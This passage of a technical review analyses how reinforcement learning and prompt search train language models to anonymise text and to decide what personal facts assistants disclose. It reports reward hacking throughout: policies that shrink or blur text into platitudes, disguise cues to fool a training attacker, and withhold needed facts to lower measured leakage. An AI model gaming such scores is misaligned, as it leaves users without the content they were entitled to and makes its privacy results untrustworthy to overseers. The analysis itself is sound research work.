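The Yelp and Twitter figures do not appear in the original paper and look like new measurements. On both datasets, the DPO model hid authors better than the PPO model, with a small loss of sentiment accuracy. This matches the earlier ranking. Yelp is the easier test because the *TAROT* models were trained on Yelp reviews.

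Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that they rely on an attacker that does not adapt. In the poster, they also report that their method lost the least protection against an attacker trained on some of the rewrites, but they give no figures. They do not make clear whether the classifier that supplied the entropy reward was also the test attacker. If it was, the results show how well the policy beat the attacker it was trained against.

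### Searching for instructions instead of training

*TAROT* also tested a simple alternative to training, instructing GPT-3.5 in one sentence to obfuscate the author's style. The attacker still picked the correct film reviewer out of ten 66.67 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 sometimes changed the style too much. For example, it rewrote an essay on gothic literature in mock-archaic English full of "hath" and "doth".

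Later work from the same research group, *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026), keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for better prompts with an algorithm called GEPA. The search starts from a prompt that only asks for an anonymised version of the text. A local model anonymises a small batch of texts, and automatic measures score the results for privacy and utility. The same model then reads the outputs and scores and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on that batch, the algorithm tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool, dropping any prompt that another beats on both privacy and utility. Once progress stalls, the feedback becomes more detailed and can include written explanations of the scores.

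Each search used 111 training texts, 111 validation texts and at most 1,500 model calls. Loiseau and colleagues prefer prompt search to fine-tuning because different kinds of text need different compromises between privacy and utility, and fine-tuning would require a separate set of weights for each compromise. A prompt takes almost no space, and a person can read it. One search also yields several prompts, some favouring privacy and others utility, so the user can choose between them. The models had 24 to 30 billion parameters and could run on an organisation's own computers, so private texts need not go to an outside company once the search is over.

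One of their five tasks uses LUAR again. The texts are clinical cases from medical exam questions. Privacy is the LUAR distance between the original and the rewrite, and utility is the share of cases in which a model can still choose the right answer. For Qwen3-30B, the search raised privacy from 3.52 to 24.6 per cent and lowered utility from 58.6 to 45.9 per cent. For Gemma 3, privacy rose from 12.0 to 14.3 per cent and utility rose from 46.8 to 56.8 per cent.

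The readable prompt shows what the search was optimising. Qwen's final instructions tell the model to disrupt the writing style aggressively, applying at least three kinds of change, and then to check its work with the question "Would a writing-style analyzer fail to detect this as a near-clone?" A designer can see such a strategy in the prompt and delete it, but after PPO or DPO has to infer it from the outputs.

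But wrecking the text can still earn a much higher privacy score than careful rewriting. A baseline that adds random noise to the model's choice of words reached a LUAR distance of 51.6 per cent on the same cases, with a utility of 9.82 per cent. Similarly, when privacy was PPO's only reward, a few words were enough to reach a distance of 59.7 per cent.

The LUAR score is also a doubtful measure of privacy for medical text. Loiseau and colleagues use it to reduce the risk of patients being identified, but the style of a case report comes from the person who wrote it. A rewrite can change all the wording and still keep the rare disease, age and town that identify the patient. Qwen's prompt asks it to generalise such details, but the LUAR score doesn't measure whether it did.

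Searching over prompts probably over-optimises a flawed score less than thousands of gradient updates do, because the model can write only what some prompt would lead it to write. The medical experiments don't test this, because they used the same privacy score to guide the search and to measure its success, with no separate authorship attacker. They also didn't include *TAROT* as a baseline, so how an optimised prompt compares with PPO or DPO at hiding an author remains unmeasured.

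## Hiding personal attributes from an attacker model

A rewrite can hide an author's style and still reveal where the author lives. The comment "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here" contains no names or addresses for software to delete, but a language model can infer from it that the writer is in Japan.

In *adversarial anonymisation*, one language model, the attacker, predicts attributes such as age, income and location from a comment, and another, the anonymiser, rewrites the comment to prevent correct predictions. These steps are repeated for several rounds. The method works well with a large commercial model, but users then have to send their private text to an outside company. Several projects have therefore trained small models that can anonymise text on the user's own computer.

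### SEAL's preference pairs

Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, used GPT-4o as attacker, anonymiser and judge of usefulness. They took comments from SynthPAI, a dataset of comments by invented people with labels for eight attributes, and had GPT-4o rewrite each comment up to three times. For every version, they recorded which attributes the attacker guessed correctly, how confident it was, and how useful the text still was.

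Their system, SEAL, fine-tunes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on these records. During SFT the model learns to rewrite comments, guess attributes and judge rewrites, so that it can later criticise its own work. DPO then trains it on pairs of rewrites that satisfy

$$p(y_w) > p(y_l) \quad\text{and}\quad u(y_w) \ge u(y_l).$$

The preferred rewrite $y_w$ must be more private than the rejected one $y_l$ and at least as useful. Utility $u$ is the average of scores for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. The privacy comparison $p$ is based on the number of attributes the attacker guesses correctly, and ties are broken by the attacker's average confidence.

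This rule excludes every pair in which the more private text is less useful. In one example, GPT-4o changes "schools" to "institutions" and then to "organizations", because the original word suggests that the author teaches. The last version hides the occupation, but it scores 8 out of 10 for meaning and the previous version scores 9, so the two cannot form a pair. The policy therefore learns only from cases in which privacy improves without any loss of usefulness, and it gets no training signal about how much meaning to give up to hide an attribute.

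Utility still fell, from 0.952 after SFT to 0.931 after DPO on the main test set of 723 comments, while the share of attributes the test attacker guessed correctly fell from 0.458 to 0.379. DPO controls only the gap between the log-ratios of the two texts in a pair, so it can push the policy towards texts vaguer than either. The low $\beta$ of 0.01 also requires very large changes, because reaching the same loss takes a gap ten times as wide as at *TAROT*'s $\beta$ of 0.1.

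SEAL's rewrites of the vending-machine comment drift in this way. After five rounds, the comment reads "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places". This hides Japan and is readable, but it keeps hardly any of the original content.

### GRASP's reward

GRASP, released in August 2026, keeps SEAL's data and SFT stage but replaces DPO with GRPO, so the scorer rates fresh rewrites throughout training. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh freeze the SFT model and give it three jobs: attacker, judge of usefulness, and reference policy for the KL penalty. The privacy reward is

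$$r_p = 0.7\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big) + 0.3\,(1 - \bar c),$$

where $n$ is the number of attributes to hide, $k$ the number that the attacker guesses with confidence, and $\bar c$ its average confidence in those guesses (zero if it makes none). Wrong guesses count as much as right ones. With $u$ again the average of the three usefulness scores, the full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.9\,r_p + 0.1\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0.55 \text{ and the length is } \tfrac12 \text{ to } 2 \text{ times the input's},\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

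If a comment has one attribute to hide and the attacker guesses it with confidence 0.9, then $r_p$ is 0.03. A rewrite that lowers the confidence to 0.5 raises $r_p$ to 0.15, and one that prevents the guess raises it to 1.

The weights favour hiding attributes over preserving utility. Hiding one more attribute out of eight adds 0.079 to $R$, even if the attacker's average confidence stays the same, while lowering utility from a perfect score to the floor subtracts only 0.045. The text is therefore protected mainly by the floor, which is weak because a readable rewrite that invents nothing has a utility of at least 0.67, even if its meaning score is zero.

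Averaging the confidence creates another weakness, because leaking a second attribute can raise the reward. Suppose all eight attributes are targets and a rewrite exposes one of them with full certainty, which gives $r_p = 0.61$. If the rewrite also leaves a clue that lets the attacker guess a second attribute with confidence 0.2, the average confidence falls from 1 to 0.6 and $r_p$ rises to 0.645. This happens only if the attacker's threshold for a confident guess is low enough to count the second guess, and there is no report of a policy learning to do this.

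The score of −1 raises the standard deviation of a group, so GRPO's rescaling shrinks the differences between the other rewrites. If seven of eight rewrites of a comment have rewards near 0.6 and the eighth breaks a limit, the standard deviation is about 0.53, and a gap of 0.1 between two acceptable rewrites becomes a gap of 0.19 in their advantages. In a group where no rewrite breaks a limit and the standard deviation is 0.05, the same gap would become 2. The policy therefore learns to stay within the limits first and learns little about privacy from any group in which a rewrite breaks one.

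### Near-empty and vague rewrites

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that, without a length limit, the policy learned to produce very short texts, which leak nothing and score well. This is unsurprising because, without the limits, a near-empty text with $r_p = 1$ and $u = 0.3$ would earn 0.93, while a careful rewrite with $r_p = 0.6$ and $u = 0.9$ would earn 0.63.

The KL weight of 0.03 is too low to cancel a difference of that size. Under the penalised objective, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the near-empty text by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. GRPO weakens the penalty further, because it divides the rewards by a standard deviation below 1, which makes them larger relative to the penalty. No experiment varied the KL weight, so its effect on GRASP's results is unknown. The ablations also lack a run without the length band, so the evidence for this failure is the researchers' account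 of their own training.

The band rules out rewrites that are too short, but not ones that have lost their content. GRASP successively rewrites "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", a comment that reveals a low income, and ends with "It can be expensive to find a place to live." Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh present the series as a success because the income cue is gone and the sentence is natural. The final version is also one word longer than the original, but it replaces a complaint about the commenter's own life with a platitude that anyone might write.

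### Cues disguised from one attacker

GRASP's example of exploitation is the version of the reward that penalises only correct guesses. The evidence for this is that the held-out attacker GLM-5 had an accuracy of 0.430 on the hard test set with this version, compared with 0.377 with the full reward.

Those figures come from different rounds. At test time the policy rewrites its own output several times, and the summary reports each version at the round with its best overall score. That was the second round for the correct-guess version and the third for the full version. The table compares the versions at the same round, with GLM-5's accuracy first and the utility score second. Lower accuracy means better privacy.

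| Version | Main, round 1 | Main, round 2 | Main, round 3 | Hard, round 1 | Hard, round 2 | Hard, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.483 / 0.951 | 0.436 / 0.919 | 0.388 / 0.905 | 0.641 / 0.953 | 0.596 / 0.932 | 0.564 / 0.917 |
| Full reward | 0.378 / 0.892 | 0.281 / 0.804 | 0.234 / 0.730 | 0.519 / 0.906 | 0.436 / 0.837 | 0.377 / 0.773 |
| Correct guesses only | 0.383 / 0.893 | 0.301 / 0.809 | 0.252 / 0.753 | 0.521 / 0.896 | 0.430 / 0.835 | 0.395 / 0.779 |
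| No utility floor | 0.272 / 0.815 | 0.212 / 0.702 | 0.215 / 0.650 | 0.443 / 0.832 | 0.370 / 0.730 | 0.313 / 0.677 |
| No attacker feedback | 0.294 / 0.823 | 0.246 / 0.734 | 0.239 / 0.693 | 0.478 / 0.861 | 0.387 / 0.761 | 0.356 / 0.717 |
| 2,000 prompts, not 5,000 | 0.373 / 0.898 | 0.306 / 0.813 | 0.253 / 0.749 | 0.510 / 0.907 | 0.426 / 0.851 | 0.382 / 0.789 |

The correct-guess version was less private in five of the six comparisons, but by two points at most. The exception was round 2 on the hard set, where it was slightly more private, at 0.430 against 0.436. The direction mostly fits the explanation, and disguised cues may well have occurred. But the effect is far smaller than the 5.3 points in the summary, and with one training run per version it could be chance.

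In the full system, the policy receives the attacker's current guesses before each rewrite. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh conclude that removing this feedback weakens privacy, but their comparison has the same mismatch. At matching rounds, the version without feedback was more private in five of six cases, though it also lost more meaning. The feedback seems to make each edit more restrained.

Training on 5,000 prompts instead of 2,000 made little difference. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing over-optimisation. On the hard set, the longer run changed GLM-5's accuracy by a point or less in each round and lowered utility by up to 1.6 points. Privacy may have stopped improving by 2,000 prompts, but two training lengths are too few to locate a peak.

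### Meaning lost over repeated rewriting

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh introduced the utility floor because policies kept removing meaning to increase privacy from one round to the next. Without the floor, utility on the main set fell from 0.815 after one round to 0.650 after three. With the floor, it fell from 0.892 to 0.730. The declines are nearly identical, at 0.165 and 0.162, so the floor raised utility after the first round without slowing the later loss.

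This is probably because GRPO training covers a single round. The judge compares each rewrite with the text the policy received, which may already be partly anonymised, and the reward does not limit the total loss over several rounds.

One round without the floor did about as much as two rounds with it. On the main set, attacker accuracy was 0.272 and utility 0.815 without the floor, compared with 0.281 and 0.804 with it. The floor mainly made each step smaller, which is convenient for a user who wants to stop early. It may have done more on the hard set, where the third round with the floor was almost as private as the second round without it (0.377 against 0.370) and kept more utility (0.773 against 0.730).

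The average utility score also hides how much meaning is lost. In its most private round on the main set, GRASP's utility of 0.683 is the average of 0.982 for readability, 0.646 for freedom from invented content and only 0.421 for meaning. Most of this loss is an ordinary privacy–utility trade-off, but further rounds can remove meaning without lowering the attacker's accuracy. Between the second and third rounds without the floor, accuracy on the main set rose from 0.212 to 0.215 while utility fell from 0.702 to 0.650.

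### Attributes left exposed

In GRASP, optimisation failed when the confidence term was removed. GLM-5 guessed 62.6% of the attributes in the best round, compared with 62.0% from the original comments, and further rounds didn't help.

The likely cause is a missing learning signal. Suppose a comment exposes one attribute and each sampled rewrite has a 5 per cent chance of hiding it. In a group of eight, all the rewrites fail about two thirds of the time. Only the small utility term then separates them, and it favours the one closest to the original. With the confidence term, a rewrite that lowers the attacker's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 scores higher than the others, so the policy can improve gradually.

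SEAL provides independent support. Without confidence scores, its DPO stage did not reduce the test attacker's accuracy on the main set, which was 0.460 after SFT alone and 0.464 after DPO. With confidence scores, accuracy after DPO was 0.379. Rewrites that expose equally many attributes can form a pair only if confidence breaks the tie, so the coarser score leaves fewer training examples. The benefit disappeared here too, even though DPO cannot search the scorer for flaws, which suggests a lack of information in the score more than exploitation.

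GRASP's failure was worse than SEAL's, because its policy lost the privacy it had gained from SFT, while SEAL's stayed at its SFT level. The difference may arise because GRPO magnifies the utility term and DPO has no equivalent effect. Logging the share of groups that tie on privacy would test this directly. Smaller groups tie more often (about four fifths of the time for groups of four, in the example above), and GRASP did hide less when trained with groups of four, although that run kept the confidence term.

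### GRASP and SEAL under other attackers

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared GRASP with SEAL using three models that had no part in training. Each model served as both attacker and judge of usefulness. If $P_0$ is the attacker's accuracy on the original comments, $P$ its accuracy on the rewrites and $U$ the utility, the overall score is

$$\frac{P_0 - P}{P_0} - (1 - U).$$

The table shows each method's best round.

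| Attacker and judge | SEAL, main | GRASP, main | SEAL, hard | GRASP, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.368 | 0.396 | 0.266 | 0.294 |
| Qwen3 | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.346 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.299 | 0.357 |

GRASP wins every comparison here, and 33 of 36 when each round is counted separately. The three models come from different families, so the result is hard to explain as a trick that works only on the attacker used in training. However, none of the three was trained on GRASP's rewrites, and a determined attacker could train a model on them.

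GRASP's advantage over SEAL shifted from utility to privacy as the rounds went on. In the first three rounds on the hard set, SEAL usually hid slightly more, while GRASP kept more utility under all three judges. After that, SEAL levelled off. By the sixth round, GLM-5 guessed 32.6% of the attributes from GRASP's rewrites and 37.6% from SEAL's, but GRASP's utility was lower, at 0.682 against 0.714.

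In the older adversarial loop, the large commercial models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.301 and 0.299 overall on the hard set, both just above GRASP's 0.294. They kept more of the text than GRASP did but left more attributes exposed.

On the main set, GLM-5's accuracy at guessing the author's place of birth rose from 32.1% on the original comments to 50.0% after GRASP's second round, then fell to 12.5% and returned to 50.0%. Each round rewrites the previous round's output, so the information can hardly have been removed and then restored.

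Small sample sizes are a more likely cause. The figure for the original comments matches 9 correct guesses out of 28, whereas all five of GRASP's figures are multiples of one eighth and may be based on as few as eight comments. For marital status, SEAL's figures of 0.324 and 0.425 match 24 out of 74 and 31 out of 73. GRASP's figures of 0.409 and 0.182 fit neither total but match 9 out of 22 and 4 out of 22. The two methods may therefore not have been tested on the same comments.

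The main-set figures also vary between experiments. After one round, the full version of GRASP has an accuracy of 0.319 in the comparison with SEAL and 0.378 in the ablation. On the hard set, these figures are 0.521 and 0.519. Place-of-birth accuracy on that set falls from 0.908 in the original texts to about 0.12 with both methods. The hard set is therefore better evidence that GRASP improves on SEAL.

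### AgentStealth and the correct-guess reward

*AgentStealth* used the reward that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn against. A rewrite scores 1 for privacy if the attacker guesses wrong and 0 if it guesses right. This score makes up half of the total reward, and the other half measures how much of the original wording the rewrite keeps.

GRPO added very little to the gains from SFT. The attacker's first guess was wrong for 62.6 per cent of attributes after SFT and 63.7 per cent after GRPO, while the utility score rose from 0.78 to 0.79. With only 200 test texts, the 1.1-point gain could easily be chance. A second measure, the share of attributes better protected than in the original text, fell from 43.5 to 43.3 per cent. The 12.3 per cent improvement in anonymity reported in the paper is relative to an untrained Llama model in the adversarial loop, where the figure was 56.7 per cent, and most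 of it comes from SFT.

Training lasted only 200 steps, with just two rewrites per group. If the attacker guesses right 37 per cent of the time, independently for each rewrite, both rewrites succeed or both fail in 53 per cent of groups. In those groups, word overlap alone determines which rewrite GRPO reinforces. With only two samples, the rewrites also get equal and opposite advantages, however small the difference in their rewards. More than half of the updates may therefore have favoured copying.

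A run without SFT fits this account. Its rewrites kept more of the original wording than the untrained model's did in the same workflow (a utility of 0.86 against 0.80), and the attacker's share of wrong guesses rose only from 52.5 to 53.2 per cent. The reward fell during that run, so the optimisation failed.

It is unknown whether the SFT-trained policy also learned to disguise cues. Its gain was too small to reveal much exploitation, and *AgentStealth* does not clearly identify the model that attacked the test texts.

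### Imagined leaks

GRASP penalises the policy for every confident guess the attacker makes, including wrong ones, so that it doesn't reward disguise. The risk is that attackers sometimes guess confidently without evidence, and a policy that has to prevent those guesses will delete harmless text.

Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, studied this problem without training anything. They ran the adversarial loop with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model as both attacker and anonymiser. The attacker kept reporting imaginary or negligible leaks, which they call *ghost leaks*, and the anonymiser kept editing in response. In one example, one writer's joke that a sitting room full of screens resembled NASA's control centre became "the space I'm in now closely resembles a space".

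The proposed remedy adds an *arbitrator*, which is the same model given another prompt to grade each reported leak as high, medium, low or invalid. The anonymiser acts only on leaks above a chosen grade, and the loop stops when no such leaks remain. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the held-out attacker and judge on 525 synthetic Reddit conversations.

| Version | Attacker's accuracy | Utility | Meaning (out of 10) |
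|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.444 | 1.000 | 10.0 |
| Loop with arbitrator | 0.213 | 0.879 | 7.1 |
| Loop without arbitrator | 0.195 | 0.730 | 3.5 |

Duan and colleagues compare methods by the utility lost per unit of privacy gained. This ratio is about 0.52 between the original text and the arbitrated version. The unarbitrated loop gains another 0.018 of privacy but loses 0.149 of utility, a ratio of about 8.2. This follows the same pattern as over-optimisation through training, although no weights change. The anonymiser keeps editing the text to defeat its attacker model after the real privacy gain has almost stopped.

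Varying the arbitrator's threshold gives more direct evidence that the extra edits are useless. When the anonymiser also acted on leaks graded low, utility fell from 0.879 to 0.837 and the held-out attacker improved slightly, from 0.213 to 0.224. Human annotators confirmed as genuine 90 per cent of the leaks graded high, 37 per cent of those graded medium and 20 per cent of those graded low. The arbitrator thus approved many false alarms, but it seldom dismissed a real leak.

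The problem persisted with a bigger model. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the loop, the arbitrator raised utility from 0.826 to 0.924 and left the attacker's accuracy almost unchanged. DeepSeek was also the judge in that test, so it may have scored its own rewrites too highly. The arbitrator's main drawback is that it requires more computation, raising the number of tokens per conversation from about 18,000 to 31,000.

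Duan and colleagues also trained SEAL using its published recipe and tested it on the same conversations. Privacy was strong, at 0.179, but utility was only 0.464. On 885 real posts about health, the attacker's accuracy was 0.023 and utility was 0.630. Their table gives SEAL's rewrites of the conversations 9.3 out of 10 for meaning and 1.5 for readability. The two columns are probably swapped, because the rewrites share very little wording with the originals.

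They argue that SEAL learned from GPT-4o how to edit but not when to stop. The change of material may also be a cause, since SEAL trained on SynthPAI's mostly short comments. GRASP starts from the same SFT recipe and might fail in the same way, but it has not been tested on these texts. An arbitrator could filter the frozen attacker's guesses before they enter GRASP's reward. The reward would then penalise only inferences that the text supports, whether or not they are correct, which might discourage both disguise and needless deletion.

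Writing false attributes into the text worked surprisingly well in these tests. IncogniText, which prompts a model to do this, reduced the held-out attacker's accuracy on the conversations to 0.123, the lowest of any method. So a misleading cue can fool more than one attacker if it replaces the true cue rather than rewording it. However, the judge found unsupported new content in about two thirds of the rewrites.

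### A reward without an attacker model

A designer can avoid false alarms from an attacker by leaving it out of the reward. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, did this with STYLE-MST, which uses GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The reward is a weighted sum of five scores:

- **Meaning:** the BERTScore similarity between the rewrite and the original.
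- **Length:** $\exp\big(-\alpha\,(|y|-|x|)^2/|x|^2\big)$, which is 1 when the rewrite $y$ is as long as the original $x$.
- **Format:** a bonus or penalty for following the required layout.
- **Named entities:** a penalty equal to the share of names, places and organisations that survive.
- **Style:** a score based on a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network that connects a set of points. The points are the style embeddings of earlier rewrites.

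The style score rewards unusual texts for moving towards common styles and ordinary texts for staying varied. This is meant to keep distinctive authors from standing out without making everybody sound alike.

The smooth length score is a weaker constraint than GRASP's band because the policy can offset a low length score with gains in the other reward terms. With $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of 0.2, even an almost empty text loses only about 0.13 in reward. Shi and colleagues report neither $\alpha$ nor the five weights, so the actual penalty is unknown.

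The entity score measures whether the original names are gone, not whether the replacements are true. In one bar review, the system replaces Old Metairie, a neighbourhood near New Orleans, with "the Oakwood district". Its instructions call for such fake values, so the new name, like Kassem's invented address, is intended but misleading. The score also does not count clues that contain no name, such as vending machines in apartment walls.

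An authorship classifier tested on Yelp reviews by ten authors had a macro-F1 of 0.505 on STYLE-MST's output and between 0.66 and 0.69 on the output of three rival methods. STYLE-MST's sentiment accuracy was close to the best rival's. On Twitter, the macro-F1 for the author's gender fell to 0.357. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 0.333 on a balanced test, so the gender classifier had almost no usable signal left.

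GRPO accounts for about half of the improvement on Yelp. It lowered the authorship score from 0.745 to 0.622, and additions to the prompt and the style memory lowered it further to 0.505. The last step, written reasoning before each rewrite, lowered the authorship score by 0.044 but left similarity, diversity and sentiment identical to four decimal places. Different rewrites are unlikely to produce identical scores on all three, so the row for this step may contain an error.

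Shi and colleagues also describe the attack inconsistently. In one place, they say that they tested an authorship classifier on the rewritten texts, as an attacker reading an anonymised review would. In another, they say that they trained the classifiers on rewritten texts and tested them on the originals. Under the second description, a low score would mean that a classifier trained on the rewrites is bad at recognising the same writers' other texts. That is useful protection, but it does not show that the rewrites themselves are anonymous.

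## Teaching assistants what to disclose and what to withhold

An assistant that writes emails or consults other models for a user decides which of the user's information to share. A policy trained to protect privacy in this role can score well by disclosing nothing. The damage is harder to notice than in a model that rewrites text. A blog post cut to four words is obviously broken, but an email to a tutoring centre can read well even if it omits the topic the student needs help with.

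### Counting required and restricted facts

Contextual integrity is the principle that information should flow only as its setting permits. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this principle into a reward that counts keywords. GPT-4 wrote 729 tasks, each with a request and a list of facts. It marked each fact as required for the task or restricted in that setting, and gave it a short keyword. In one task, a student, Emily Johnson, wants to email a tutoring centre. The required keywords are "Emily", "MATH201" and "integrals". The restricted keywords are "123 Maple", from her address, "uncle", from a note about a relative's health, and "C-", her last grade.

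If $A$ is the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones, the reward is

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|},$$

and a reply in the wrong format scores −1. An email with all three required keywords and no restricted ones scores 1. One that includes every fact scores 0, and so does one that includes none, so silence has no advantage over telling the tutoring centre everything.

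The policy still has an incentive to withhold a fact that may be restricted. With three required facts and two restricted ones, which is close to the average task, including a required fact adds 1/3 to the reward and including a restricted one subtracts 1/2. Including a fact therefore raises the expected reward only if the fact is more than 60 per cent likely to be required.

Lan and colleagues trained several models with GRPO. In the table, integrity is the percentage of replies with no restricted keyword, utility is the percentage with every required keyword, and completeness is the percentage that meet both conditions. Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

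| Model | Integrity | Utility | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 / 57.8 | 53.1 / 51.6 | 12.5 / 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 / 75.0 | 62.5 / 67.2 | 29.7 / 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 / 78.1 | 67.2 / 64.1 | 37.5 / 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 / 89.1 | 67.3 / 82.8 | 24.5 / 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 29.7 / 75.0 | 73.4 / 60.1 | 18.7 / 46.9 |

Integrity rose sharply in every model. Most of the figures are consistent with a test of 64 tasks, so the drop in utility for Qwen2.5-14B amounts to two emails. The DeepSeek model's 13-point loss is harder to dismiss. Mistral's figures from before training are consistent with only 49 tasks, perhaps because its other replies had the wrong format, so its gains are less certain.

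Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, also varies the weights on the two parts of the reward. When restricted keywords counted four times as much as required ones, a perfect email scored only 0.25 more than silence. The 7B model still included everything required in 68.8 per cent of its replies, about the same as with equal weights. The KL coefficient of 0.001 was far too small to restrain the policy, so the reward for including required facts was apparently enough to prevent silence.

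### What string matching misses

If Emily's email mentions "a seriously ill relative" instead of her uncle, it reveals the secret, but the reward does not change. The reward can also penalise harmless messages. In another task, a user asks the assistant to book a restaurant table for "my private event", and one of the restricted keywords is "private". An ordinary booking message that repeats the user's description therefore loses part of its reward. A required fact also earns nothing if the assistant rewords it, for example by writing "integration" instead of "integrals".

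A policy could exploit the first flaw by learning to paraphrase secrets. Results on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of longer tasks with tools such as email and Slack, suggest that paraphrasing did not explain most of the improvement. PrivacyLens uses a judge model to detect leaks, so a paraphrased secret is less likely to escape detection. The 7B model's leak rate was 44.8 per cent before training, with a prompt asking it to reason about contextual integrity, and 33.7 per cent after training. Its helpfulness score fell slightly, from 2.13 to 2.08 out of 3.

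Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, try to close the gap in the reward itself. They train a small model on the user's device to rewrite queries before sending them to a remote model. Their reward counts a leak if all the main words of a restricted phrase appear or if BERTScore finds a close enough match in meaning. Any leak scores −1. An empty query also scores −1, to discourage silence.

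That rule can still favour queries that disclose too little. A one-word query that leaks nothing scores 0, which is better than the score for a leak. For longer queries, the reward is the share of essential phrases kept, raised to a power below 1, minus a penalty for excess length. If the power is 0.5, a query that keeps one of four essential phrases with no risk of leaking scores 0.5, while a query that keeps all four but has a 30 per cent chance of leaking scores 0.4 on average.

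*PrivAct* (2026) rewards helpfulness only when nothing leaks, and when something does leak, it penalises a helpful reply more than an unhelpful one. This prevents the policy from earning more reward by leaking a little to be more helpful, but it also favours caution whenever the policy is unsure about a fact.

### Needless withholding

Later experiments with the keyword reward found more utility loss than the original experiment did. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained seven models with this reward, and utility fell on four. The largest drop was on Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 68.5 to 58.9 per cent, while integrity rose from 43.8 to 57.5 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, utility rose from 52.6 to 78.4 per cent. These results may understate what the keyword reward can do, because the paper promotes a rival method and trained only a small add-on to each model.

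The clearest evidence of needless withholding comes from *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 599 people to compare pairs of assistant replies and mark whether each reply leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed. They then trained small models with three different rewards. The table gives the percentage of test replies that leaked, followed by the percentage that omitted something.

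| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 / 41.2 | 56.1 / 53.4 |
| Keywords | 42.9 / 54.2 | 38.3 / 61.5 |
| Reward model trained on preferences and leak labels | 46.8 / 59.3 | 27.8 / 62.4 |
| Judge model that reads people's comments on the same task | 41.2 / 48.8 | 28.6 / 51.2 |

On Nemotron, the last two rewards led to almost the same leak rate, but the reward model's policy omitted needed facts in 62.4 per cent of replies, against 51.2 per cent for the other. Its leak rate was less than one point lower, so protecting the user does not fully explain the 11 extra points of omission. Tamber and colleagues had left omissions out of the reward model's training because people marked too few of them. The reward model predicted people's preferences between existing replies with 83 per cent accuracy, but it was a poor guide to how much a new reply should include.

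Near-empty replies probably do not explain these omissions, because in both runs Tamber and colleagues penalised replies shorter than half the average length of the two replies that people had compared. A policy could still avoid the penalty while leaving out what mattered. The evaluation somewhat favours the judge-based reward, because the test judges also read people's comments. Omissions are hard to judge, and the test judges agreed only modestly with careful human labels.

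*Loyal Agents* (2026), which rewards task progress minus a leakage penalty, notes the same risk that an agent can lower its measured leakage by saying less and achieving less. Prompting can also cause this problem. An abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reports that even prompts urging privacy lead models to share everything or nothing.

### A medical assistant that consults remote models

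A hospital may want to run a small model on its own computers and let it send queries to a stronger remote model. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) trained such a local model on records of emergency visits. It predicts the diagnosis, whether the patient will go home, and, for admitted patients, whether the hospital will record a procedure. It can consult three remote specialists, all simulated by GPT-5.6-Luna, which may request more information, including the patient's employer or household. Before sending anything out of the hospital, the local model checks a memory of lessons from earlier consultations.

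The records contain no names, so Wang and colleagues added invented personal details such as an occupation, an address and a next of kin. Ordinary clinical facts can also identify a patient in combination, so withholding the personal details is not enough. The researchers measure this risk with *k-anonymity*, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002. Here $k$ is the number of patients in a registry who match everything the messages reveal.

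Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol are the only women over 80 in a small registry. A message about Carol that mentions only an elderly woman matches all three, so $k = 3$. If it adds that she arrived by ambulance, as only Beth and Carol did, then $k = 2$. Messages from a later visit match Carol, Dora and Eve, so $k = 3$ for that visit. Only Carol matches both visits, so $k = 1$ for anyone who links them.

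The reward for one visit is

$$R = \text{accuracy} + 0.5\,\Delta + 0.4\,\bar{A}.$$

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The discretion term $\Delta$ is the share of the invented personal details that the local model did not send. The anonymity term $\bar{A}$ comes from a training attacker, a frozen copy of Gemma 4 12B, which extracts clinical and demographic facts from the messages. For a set of messages $Q$, the score is

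$$A(Q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\log k_g(Q)}{\log N},$$

where $N = 205{,}504$ is the size of the registry and $k_g$ counts matches as the comparison takes in more and more specific groups of facts. (A count of zero is treated as one.) $\bar{A}$ averages this score for all the messages together with the score for the specialist who learned the most. Because of the logarithm, going from 20 matching patients to 10 costs as much as going from 2,000 to 1,000.

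### Fixed scores for silence

If the local model sends nothing, every patient in the registry still matches and no personal detail has leaked. By the formula, both privacy terms would be 1, adding 0.9 to the reward. Wang and colleagues instead give such episodes a discretion score of 0.9 and an anonymity score of 0.65, which add

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.71.$$

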